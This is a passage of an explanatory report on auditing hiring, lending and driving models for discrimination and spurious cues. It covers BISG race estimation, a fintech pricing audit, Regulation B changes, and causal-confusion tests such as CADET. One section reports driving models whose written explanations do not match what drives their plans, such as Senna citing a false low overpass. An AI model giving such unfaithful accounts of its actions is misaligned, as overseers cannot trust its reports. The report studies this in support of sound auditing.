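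*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software whose workings are much less clear. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, and Workday denies that its software discriminates. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims go ahead, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Under that theory, companies that sell such software could be liable even though the employers do the hiring. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

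A matched test could help answer that question, but age is hard to vary on its own. If the auditor moves the graduation date back by 20 years without changing the jobs, the older applicant has a 20-year gap in employment. If the auditor fills the gap with more jobs, the older applicant has more experience. The best compromise is probably to test both versions and a third that fills the gap with work unrelated to the job, and check whether the older applicant does worse in all three.

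## Testing lending models when race is not recorded

Unlike someone who writes test résumés to suggest particular groups, an auditor who tests a lending model on real borrowers usually doesn't know their race, because American lenders generally may not ask. The ban comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974. It keeps information about race from loan officers, but it also leaves lenders without the data to check how their models treat racial groups.

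Mortgages are the main exception, since lenders must record and report mortgage applicants' race. Regulation B also lets lenders collect race to test themselves, but few do. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators who work on lending discrimination. They report that lenders generally have no record of applicants' race outside mortgages, partly because regulators have accepted estimates of race instead.

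### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts this for where the applicant lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula, which is Bayes' rule:

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r′* | *s*) P(*g* | *r′*).

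Here *r* is a racial group, *s* the surname and *g* the area. P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the group's whole population that lives in the area, and the sum runs over all groups. Here is one estimate, with invented figures:

| Group | Share of people with this surname | Group members living in the area, per 100,000 | Product | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 45% | 4 | 1.80 | 75% |
| White | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 21% |
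| Other | 5% | 2 | 0.10 | 4% |

The products add up to 2.40, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. If the same person moves to an area where 0.5, 2 and 1 of every 100,000 members of the three groups live, the estimated chance that they are Black falls from 75% to 18%. The method therefore tends to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white areas and white people who live in mostly Black ones.

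The formula also assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Relatives who share a surname often live near one another, so the assumption is not quite true.

An auditor can use the estimates as weights, so that this borrower's loan counts 75% towards the Black total, or give each borrower the most likely label.

### How the errors distort an audit

Xin and colleagues measured the errors using North Carolina's voter register, which records voters' self-reported race. They estimated the race of about 1.85 million voters in 100 postcodes, with a version of the method that also uses first names. The race it rated most likely was correct for 81% of voters. But of the voters who called themselves Black, it labelled only 65% as Black and 32% as white.

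They then assigned each voter the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same postcode, and compared racial groups. The table shows how much more each group paid than white voters, in dollars a month.

| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
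| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The middle column shows the effect of putting people in the wrong group. About 22% of the voters labelled Black were white, which lowered that group's average to $2.08 above the true white average. The group labelled white included many Black voters, which raised its average by $0.37. The measured gap between the two groups is therefore $1.71, about a third smaller than the real one.

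Yet when Xin and colleagues compared the actual premiums, the estimated gap for Black voters was 29% too large. After they controlled for age, sex and the postcode's income, poverty and unemployment, it was 31% too large. For every 100 Black voters a postcode had above the state-wide share, the software labelled about 22 too many people as Black, relative to its average error. The software was therefore more likely to label a white person as Black if they lived in a mostly Black postcode, where they also paid the postcode's higher premium.

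This second effect is probably smaller in lending than in car insurance, because the premiums in the study differed only by postcode, age and sex, while loan prices also depend on the borrower's own credit history. Loan studies that Xin and colleagues cite have found errors in both directions, so an auditor shouldn't assume that estimated race makes a lender look either better or worse than it is. A lender that also offers mortgages can estimate race for its mortgage applicants and compare the results with the race on record to find the direction of its own errors.

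### An audit of a fintech lender's prices

For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) had unusually good access to a large American online platform that makes unsecured personal loans. Software alone decides who gets a loan and at what price. The main dataset covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, with every monthly repayment. A separate dataset covered 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including rejected ones.

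The researchers had every input to the platform's underwriting model, but the inputs are proprietary. The paper describes them only as a mix of traditional and non-traditional information, so readers can't judge which ones might act as proxies. The platform had estimated borrowers' race with BISG and their gender from first names.

Coots and colleagues tested whether the lender earned the same return from each group, an idea they take from the economist Gary Becker. Suppose a lender makes ten one-year loans of $1,000 at 20% interest, and one borrower repays nothing. The other nine repay $10,800, a return of 8%. If two in ten borrowers in another group repay nothing, the lender would have to charge that group 35% to earn the same 8%. If it charged them 30%, it would earn less, and the group would be getting a better deal than its risk warranted.

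For real loans, with monthly repayments, the researchers used the internal rate of return. This is the rate *i* that solves

*L* = Σ *Cₜ* / (1 + *i*)*ᵗ*,

where *L* is the amount lent and *Cₜ* is the repayment in month *t*. They then converted *i* to an annual rate.

Comparing default rates would have been simpler but misleading, because they can differ between groups that faced the same rule. Suppose a lender judges every applicant's risk of default correctly and accepts everyone whose risk is below 10%. If most accepted applicants in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the second group will default more often. If the lender also prices each risk correctly, the returns from the two groups should still be equal.

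| Group | Average interest rate | Default rate | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Black borrowers paid too little for their risk compared with other racial groups. Women paid too much compared with men, because they paid almost the same interest rate but defaulted less often.

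The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so it was probably not accepting lower returns from them on purpose because they were safer. Coots and colleagues also estimated what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for, and found the same pattern. The lower returns therefore don't seem to be explained by Black borrowers and men being better at shopping around and accepting only good offers.

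The remaining explanation is that the platform's model misjudged risk. The lender withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or gender. Their model underestimated the default rate for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. Among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, which suggests that the platform's model made the same errors.

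Adding race and gender corrected the errors but raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. An auditor who compared only AUCs would have concluded that race and gender made no difference. With the corrected model, the approval rate would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by about 1.5 points for women. Black borrowers' average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points.

No lender could legally use that model, because setting a price by race or gender is disparate treatment, even when it makes the price more accurate. Leaving out race and gender can also be a problem. Under the law when Coots and colleagues wrote, a price gap that creditworthiness could not explain might count as disparate impact. They suggest looking for new inputs that would explain the difference in risk, but don't know what these would be or whether a lender could collect them.

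The evidence that loans to women are mispriced seems stronger than the evidence on race. BISG estimates race partly from the borrower's address, so part of what looks like an effect of race may be an effect of neighbourhood. The test also covers only people who got loans, so it would miss a lender that turned away Black applicants at random and charged the rest fairly.

The bigger limitation for an auditor looking for proxies is that a model can earn equal returns across groups and still use proxies. A model that inferred every applicant's sex from other inputs could price women's loans accurately and pass. A profit test detects groups that pay the wrong price, so the auditor still needs a separate test of whether the model relies on sex or race.

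### Clues from phones and browsers

Some inputs that lenders call non-traditional predict repayment for reasons nobody can fully explain. In the best-known study, *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), Tobias Berg and colleagues examined about 270,000 purchases from a German online shop that let customers pay after delivery. They used only data that any website can record, such as the device type, the email provider, the time of day and whether the customer mistyped an email address. These data predicted default with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.68 for a credit bureau's score and 0.74 for the two combined.

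The difference in default rates between iPhone and Android users was about as large as that between people with a median credit score and people at the 80th percentile. iPhones cost more, so the phone is probably a clue to income. The link between typing errors and unpaid bills is harder to explain. Typing errors could reflect carelessness, haste, poor eyesight or an unfamiliar language, so a lender that penalised them might be penalising disability or national origin.

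Anyone can name cues such as device type, which makes them easier to audit than a pattern in pixels. Only their link to repayment is unexplained. An auditor can vary the device type in matched applications, then check whether the device still predicts repayment among people with the same income.

Alternative data can also help people whom credit bureaus serve badly. In *Invisible Primes* (2022), Marco Di Maggio and colleagues found that a fintech platform's model accepted borrowers who had low credit scores and short credit histories but were unlikely to default. But Coots and colleagues later audited a platform that used non-traditional data and found that it still misjudged the risk of Black borrowers and women.

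### Searching for a less discriminatory model

To look for a less discriminatory alternative, a lender can:

1. Choose a measure of accuracy and a measure of disparity, and decide how much accuracy it will give up, before training any alternatives.
2. Train many candidates, with different inputs, settings and training samples.
3. Test them all on applicants whose data played no part in the training.
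4. Discard those that lose too much accuracy.
5. Choose the remaining model with the smallest disparity.
6. Test it again on fresh applicants, since the best of a thousand candidates may have won partly by luck.
7. Record the candidates and the reasons for the choice.

Lenders often measure accuracy with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS), which is the largest amount, across all possible cut-offs, by which the share of defaulters who score below the cut-off exceeds the share of good borrowers who do. A common measure of disparity is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. The KS values in this table come from an example that a vendor gave Black and colleagues, and the approval rates are invented.

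| Model | KS | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| A | 0.49 | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| B | 0.48 | 60% | 48% | 0.80 |
| C | 0.40 | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |

The choice of model depends on how much accuracy the lender will give up. A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy keeps the original model. One that accepts a relative loss of 2% chooses model A, and one that accepts 5% chooses model B. Model C loses 20%, which few lenders would accept.

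Errors in estimated race can also make a disparity look smaller than it is. In the North Carolina data, if we ignore other groups, about 23% of the people labelled Black were white and 11% of those labelled white were Black. If errors were this common and unrelated to approval, the original model's ratio would appear to be 0.79 when it was really 0.70. A lender that investigated only ratios below 0.75 would not investigate this model.

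### How lenders do it in practice

Every interviewee from a regulated lender described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. These teams usually start by ranking models by risk, and they give the closest review to models used to approve or price loans. They then review the inputs, and many keep a red list of forbidden inputs, a yellow list of inputs that need more analysis and a green list of inputs clearly connected to credit. They also ask whether an input makes intuitive sense and whether it correlates strongly with a protected attribute.

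Lenders' testing practices vary widely. Some compare approval rates between groups. One lender compared its model's predictions with each group's past default rates and treated a match as sufficient justification. Another often did not test models built from ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change as a result. Most testing covered only race and sex, although the law also protects age, religion and other attributes.

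Most lenders looking for a less discriminatory model use "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one input, retrain the model and measure the gap between groups again. This works badly if hundreds of inputs each carry a little information about race, and an integrated model may have no separate inputs to drop. Several interviewees said the method no longer works for complex models. A few lenders train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1% or 2% of the best.

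Law and office politics also limit the search. Many lenders think that any use of race while building a model risks disparate treatment, so they don't let the model's builders see race data or even the results of the bias tests. One engineer said that builders were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its builders a tool that reported a model's bias, but limited how often they could run it, in case they could infer from 150 attempts who belonged to which group.

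Business managers make the final decision, and many refuse any loss of accuracy. The vendor with the KS example had heard modellers reject a KS of 0.49 because it was not 0.50. The vendor also pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. This is a good argument, because it is hard to call avoiding a loss a business necessity when the loss is too small to justify retraining.

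Black and colleagues don't claim that their sample represents the industry, and they interviewed nobody from smaller lenders. Their most important finding for the future is probably that, according to interviewees, lenders test mainly because federal examiners visit and ask to see the results, and much less because they fear lawsuits. The interviews took place before the federal government changed its rules in 2026.

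### Giving reasons for a refusal

Under Regulation B, a lender that rejects an applicant must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

Finding the main reason an applicant was turned down is straightforward with a traditional scorecard, which gives points for each factor. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. If the applicant is 30 points below that average on late payments and 5 below on income, late payments are the main reason.

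Under the commentary, a lender must disclose the factor behind a refusal, such as the age of a car, even if its relevance is unclear to the applicant. So a lender that marks people down for their type of phone can comply by giving that as the reason, without knowing why it predicts repayment.

A cue that people cannot name is much harder to disclose. For example, a model might read two years of an applicant's raw bank transactions and reject the applicant because of a faint pattern in the order and timing of those transactions. Software can calculate how much each transaction contributed to the rejection, but there may be hundreds of contributions, all tiny. The lender could give the reason as "pattern of transactions", which is accurate but vague, or "insufficient income", which is more specific but may be false. It could also write a more precise description and check whether it predicts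 the model's scores. If no description passes, the safest course is to use a model whose inputs people can name.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders not to tick the nearest box on the bureau's sample form when it did not match the real reason. The bureau withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the second as withdrawn too. The duty to give reasons still applies because it is in ECOA and Regulation B.

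### Regulation B and state enforcement in late 2026

For decades, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law through disparate impact. The CFPB removed this test in a rule issued on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July 2026, and the regulation now states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, as the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

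According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB told Congress in the spring that it had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. If a model found a tacit cue by itself, there would be no such evidence. If lenders test mainly to satisfy examiners, many will probably now test less.

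Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Two nonprofit groups filed the first in Washington in May with BLDS, which does statistical analysis for lenders and others, and SolasAI, a software company, according to *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in Boston on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them.

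The main question is whether ECOA itself allows disparate-impact claims, regardless of the regulation. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that it does. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well decide that ECOA does not allow these claims because it lacks the wording that usually supports them. Until a court rules, lenders have to follow the new regulation. Mortgage lenders also have to comply with the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims.

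States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at each applicant's college in its underwriting. It also alleged that the company had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, failed to test its models for disparate impact, and given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models, set up written controls on its use of AI, and report to the state.

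A college's default rate is a named cue with an obvious connection to repayment, so a simple review of the inputs could have flagged it. The case is more useful as a guide to what a state may expect, including regular testing and accurate reasons as well as fair results.

New Jersey has gone further, with a new rule on disparate impact. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Lenders have some room between the two prohibitions because they can train many models without race and use race data only to compare the finished ones. Some of the lenders in Black and colleagues' study already do this with their lawyers' approval, but the fintech audit suggests it won't always be enough to correct the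 error.

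## Testing driving models for irrelevant and discriminatory cues

A driving model plans the car's path several times a second, and each plan changes what its cameras record next. It can therefore learn to use the results of its past driving as cues for what to do now, a shortcut that a lending model can't learn because it usually scores each applicant only once.

Most integrated driving models learn by imitation. Developers record the camera images and the car's speed while people drive, then train the model to predict what the drivers did. This training rewards the model for using any cue that accompanies braking, so the model can learn to rely on cues that did not make the driver brake. Researchers call this mistake causal confusion.

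### Braking for the brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two models. One trains on images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. The other trains on the same images with the dashboard covered, and it learns to brake for pedestrians. Only the second model drives well, although the first had more information.

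An ordinary accuracy test would miss a model that brakes only when it sees the car's own brake light on. Suppose a one-minute recording has ten images a second and the driver brakes once. A model that copies the light is wrong in only two of the 600 images, one when braking starts, before the light comes on, and one when it ends. But when this model drives, the light comes on only if the model brakes, and the model brakes only if the light is on, so the car never stops.

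*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains that the light predicts braking because a hazard on the road leads to both. An auditor could break this link by switching the light on and off at random. A human driver would ignore the light, but the first model would brake whenever it came on.

The same thing happens with more natural inputs. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model that received the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't. When both models drove the car, the first drove just over half as far as the second and had nearly twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied widely.

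More recordings of the same kind won't help, because the light accompanies braking in those too. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as a continuing hazard of imitation learning, with a separate fix for each known case. It also cites an earlier paper that attributed such failures to feedback, which leads the model into situations its training data did not cover. An auditor can test the model by changing the cue and measuring the response, whichever explanation is correct.

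### Driving with blank images

In 2023 many researchers judged driving models on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. They measured the average distance between the path a model planned for the next three seconds and the path the human driver took. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave blank images to VAD, a leading model at the time. VAD could no longer detect any objects, yet its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they restored the images and halved the speed reported to the model, the error rose to 3.19 metres. A small network that never received an image had an error of 0.35 metres.

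The car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the data, so continuing at the same speed is usually close to what the driver did. A planner should use the car's speed, so a false speed should change its plan. The result with blank images is more worrying. Other measures showed more of the damage, with the collision rate rising from 0.33% to 0.54% and the rate at which planned paths crossed the edge of the road rising from 2.5% to 3.7%. An auditor who checked only the average distance could have concluded that the model drove nearly as well without its cameras.

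### Comparing influence with physics

Blanking the cameras shows whether a model relies on images at all, but an auditor also needs to know which objects affect the plan. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, describe a method for integrated models that build an internal list of detected objects on the way from image to plan. It needs no retraining:

1. Run the model on a scene and save the planned path.
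2. Remove one object from the internal list, run the planning stage again and measure how far the path moves.
3. Do this for every object and divide each movement by the largest one. This gives each object an influence between 0 and 1.
4. Estimate from the object's position, speed and type whether it could physically affect the car. This gives a plausibility between 0 and 1.
5. Calculate suspicion = influence × (1 − plausibility).

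Plausibility is high if the object is in the car's path, is about to enter it, or is likely to collide with the car soon. The software lowers the plausibility when the detector is unsure that the object exists, and gives extra weight to vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. It flags an object if its suspicion is above 0.5 and its plausibility is below 0.6.

No one knows which objects a real model should have ignored, so Guo and colleagues first tested the method on 400 simulated scenes. They wrote a simple planner that braked for real hazards and gave it two faults, braking for mailboxes in any weather and for billboards in sunshine. The last column of this table applies the formula to the averages they report.

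| Object | Average plausibility | Average influence | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in or entering the car's path | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Pedestrian | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Billboard | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The billboard's average is low because only a third of the scenes were sunny. Guo and colleagues compared CADET with three simpler rules using F1, the combination of precision and recall also used in the résumé tests.

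| Rule for flagging an object | Share of flags that were right | Share of faults found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Low physical plausibility | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence that varies with the weather | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The mailbox example shows why the auditor needs a standard from outside the data. The mailbox influences the planner as much as a real hazard does, and as steadily across weather conditions, so neither measurement reveals that the association is false. The weather rule also flagged pedestrians, because the planner was rightly more careful around them at night. A matched test would not help if every recorded mailbox came with braking, because the auditor would have no contrary cases to select. The laws of motion provide an outside standard because they don't depend on the recordings, and they rule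 out a roadside mailbox moving into the car's path.

Both planted faults involved stationary roadside objects, the kind a physics-based rule is good at finding, so the high F1 is less impressive than it looks. When Guo and colleagues weakened the planner's reliance on these objects, F1 fell to 0.61, still about twice the score of the next-best rule.

They then audited SparseDrive, a public driving model, on 81 images from nuScenes. Objects that could plausibly affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence on average as those that could not (0.046 against 0.005). But the most influential irrelevant object in each image averaged 0.048, slightly more than the average relevant object. This comparison is a little unfair because each image contained about 50 detected objects, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of many small effects will be well above their average. A fairer comparison would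 be with the most influential relevant object in each image.

Suppressing the flagged objects raised SparseDrive's average error only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues conclude that this error can't measure reliance on irrelevant objects. Li and colleagues' results support that conclusion, but the plans also moved very little, so a sensitive measure might not have changed much either. The experiment also doesn't show that the car would drive better after suppression, because the model never controlled a car. The effect was much larger in one simulated scene, where the planner covered 23.0 metres while braking for three irrelevant objects and 35.9 metres once the software had suppressed them.

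Guo and colleagues also warn against checking a repair with the rule that produced it. If the repair deletes every object that a physics-based rule classifies as irrelevant, then testing whether deleting those objects changes the plan will always give a perfect score. They avoided this in the simulated scenes by inserting a new irrelevant object after the audit. On a scale where 1 means the plan did not change, the repair raised the score from 0.82 to 0.97.

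### What physics cannot judge

A person's position and speed reveal little about what they will do. Suppose two pedestrians are standing still at the kerb, one leaning forward and watching for a gap in the traffic, the other facing away from the road and reading a phone. The physical rule gives them the same plausibility, but a good driver slows down for the first and keeps an eye on the second. If a model did this by reading posture and gaze, CADET could flag a pedestrian who stood far enough from the car's path, even though the cue would be legitimate and might save a life.

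*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer standard with three labels. An object is active if removing it would change how the car is moving now, dormant if it could start to matter within half a second, and a distractor otherwise. For example, a pedestrian waiting beside a crossing is dormant. An AI model drafted the labels, and people had to correct them in 46% of the scenes, mostly by changing whether an object mattered. An auditor should therefore have people review the flagged objects, preferably on video, where they can see how a pedestrian is moving.

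CADET also covers only what the detector lists. A model might slow down for a particular style of building or a patch of wet road, neither of which is on the list. It might also use a shortcut that depends on many objects, each with too little influence to be flagged. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this second gap.

CADET cannot detect when a model treats pedestrians differently by race. It never flags a person on a crossing, because that person is physically relevant. It can show that the plan depends on the pedestrian, but not on which of the pedestrian's features.

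### Retraining the model

A company that finds causal confusion can try to train it away. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, give the example of a model trained on data in which other cars brake mostly at junctions. It may learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one, and react too slowly when a car brakes elsewhere. They aim to replace the ordinary prediction with

P(plan | do(scene)) = Σ P(plan | scene, context) P(context).

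The model should learn how drivers respond to a braking car within each context, such as a junction or an open road, and average those responses, weighted by how common each context is. Since nobody has labelled the contexts, software sorts the internal features of an existing model into a few typical groups to stand in for them. A new model then trains from scratch, with added components that estimate and subtract the part of each feature that the context predicts.

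Compared with a small version of VAD, the new model's average error on nuScenes fell from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and its collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. It also improved on turns, which are rare in the data, but it still relied heavily on the car's speed. When Tang and colleagues set the reported speed to zero, the old model's error rose to 6.94 metres and the new one's to 4.80, about nine times the normal level in both cases. In a simulator where the models controlled the car, the success rate rose from 14% to 19%, while the best model in the comparison reached 49%. The method seems to reduce causal confusion but not to come close to removing it. It also doesn't help outside auditors, who have to test the model that is already on the road.

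### Models that explain their driving in words

Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before or alongside the plan. These explanations can't replace a test, just as the reasons hiring models gave did not reveal their use of names. In one scene that Tang and colleagues describe, a car cut in ahead and a model called Senna slowed down safely, but its explanation was that an overpass was too low, which was false.

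Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models which objects mattered in a scene and what would happen if something changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% expected from guessing. Models' scores on the questions were almost unrelated to the accuracy of their planned paths (correlation −0.1), though with only 13 models the true correlation could lie between about −0.6 and 0.5. In a more direct test on a single scene, the researchers replaced the written reasoning of one model, Alpamayo-1.5, with text that called for contradictory manoeuvres, and its planned path did not change.

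Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested what people and models rely on by masking parts of videos recorded just before accidents. People changed their decision about whether to stop, slow down or carry on much more often when the mask covered the object that caused the accident than when it covered something else. Most of the models showed no such difference. One model changed its decision in 46% of cases whether the mask covered the cause, an irrelevant object or a random piece of background.

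Training that model to consider how an accident could have been avoided made it more cautious but not more selective. In ordinary videos without an accident, it chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25% without this training. An auditor who counted only missed hazards might mistake this caution for better understanding. Oh and Lee tested fairly small, openly available models, so their figures may not apply to the systems that car companies use.

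### Whom human drivers stop for

A model that learns by imitating drivers could also learn to discriminate if those drivers do. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014) had three Black men and three white men take turns waiting at a marked crossing in Portland, Oregon. The men were in their twenties, had similar builds and wore identical clothes. Observers recorded 88 crossings.

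| | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars that passed before one stopped | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| Average wait | 9.8 seconds | 7.4 seconds |
| First car stopped | 48.8% | 55.6% |
| Two or more cars passed | 45.2% | 22.2% |

The differences were all statistically significant except the one for the first car. The first car is the cleanest comparison, because later drivers may copy the driver in front. With only three men in each group, something else about one of them, such as how confidently he approached the kerb, could also have affected the averages.

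*Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon et al., 2017) repeated the experiment with men and women at another Portland junction, before and after the city painted a crossing there. Drivers rarely stopped for anyone at the unmarked crossing. They stopped far more often once it was marked, but less often for Black pedestrians than for white pedestrians, and less often for men than for women. According to NITC, the transport research centre that funded the study, drivers also tended to stop behind the stop line for white pedestrians and beyond it for Black pedestrians. An audit that recorded only whether the car stopped would miss this difference in where it stopped.

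*Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017) describes a Las Vegas experiment with one Black and one white woman as pedestrians. It reports that drivers in a high-income area were less likely to yield to the Black woman when she was already in the road. With only one woman of each race, the experiment can't separate race from other differences between them. Together, the three studies are reasonable evidence that some American drivers yield less readily to Black pedestrians, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much less.

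### Failing to detect and failing to yield

A car can also endanger one group more than another because its software detects that group less reliably. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) reported that standard detectors were less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin, and that neither the time of day nor partly hidden pedestrians explained the gap. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a later test of eight detectors, found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. An early version of that study also reported a gap of 7.5 points by skin tone, but the revised version emphasized age.

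Such a gap need not involve a proxy, since children take up fewer pixels and may be rarer in the training images. These tests also used still images, whereas a car captures many images of the same person and may also have radar or laser sensors. The remedy for poor detection is better data and sensors, but better sensors would not fix a model that detects everybody equally well and still yields less to some people.

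In *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, Beliveau, Haddad and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin analysed 54 days of video recorded at two junctions in 2024. They think AI could reduce bias in yielding, but warn that training on biased data could build existing disparities into detection systems. *Unyielding Bias* (Wolman, 2025) describes the team's work on how a pedestrian's appearance affects drivers, and the risk that autonomous vehicles will copy the pattern.

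No published study has yet shown that a deployed driving system learned from human drivers to yield less readily to Black pedestrians. A system could learn this, because cameras record skin colour and imitation training rewards a model for matching human drivers, including when they fail to stop. But companies can add rules that make the car yield at every crossing, and these might override whatever the model learned.

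### A test for unequal yielding

To find out, an auditor could combine edited scenes with real pedestrians:

1. Choose scenes in which drivers differ about whether to stop, such as a person waiting at the kerb of a marked crossing while the car still has room to brake comfortably. Add some in which the person has already stepped out.
2. Make two versions of each scene that differ only in the pedestrian's apparent race. Keep the clothes, posture, movement and lighting the same, and have people check the result.
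3. Run the whole driving system in a simulator where its braking affects the images that follow. Record whether it yields, when it starts to brake and where it stops.
4. Compare how early the system detects the pedestrian in each version. Then give the planning stage the same position, size and confidence for both, and run it again. Any gap that remains comes from the planning.
5. Repeat the test on a closed track with real people in identical clothes, crossing in random order.
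6. If there is a gap, retrain the model on recordings in which human drivers yield equally to both groups. If the gap disappears, the model had probably learned it from human drivers.

The first five steps could show that a system discriminates, and an outside auditor could do some of them with the company's cooperation. The sixth step needs the training data and is the only one that tests where the behaviour came from.

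The track test would need about 840 crossings by each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the 6.8 points found for the first car in Portland. Goddard and colleagues had about 44 per group. Edited scenes would require far fewer trials. If changing the pedestrian's apparent race altered the decision in 10% of pairs, the formula for matched résumés gives about 160 pairs. The track test should also use dozens of people in each group, because 840 crossings by the same three men would mostly measure how the car responds to those three.

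Age needs a different standard, because a car should arguably be more careful around a child, who may run into the road, and around an older person, who may need longer to cross. An auditor should therefore check that the car never gives either of them less room or time than it gives younger adults, rather than require identical driving around people of all ages.

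## Choosing what to do with a cue that is both useful and a proxy

There is no good reason for a driving model to use a pedestrian's race, so a company that finds its model doing so should remove the cue. The choice is harder when the cue is also useful for the model's task. An old-looking retina gives some information about the heart as well as the patient's age, and a postcode gives some about repayment as well as race.

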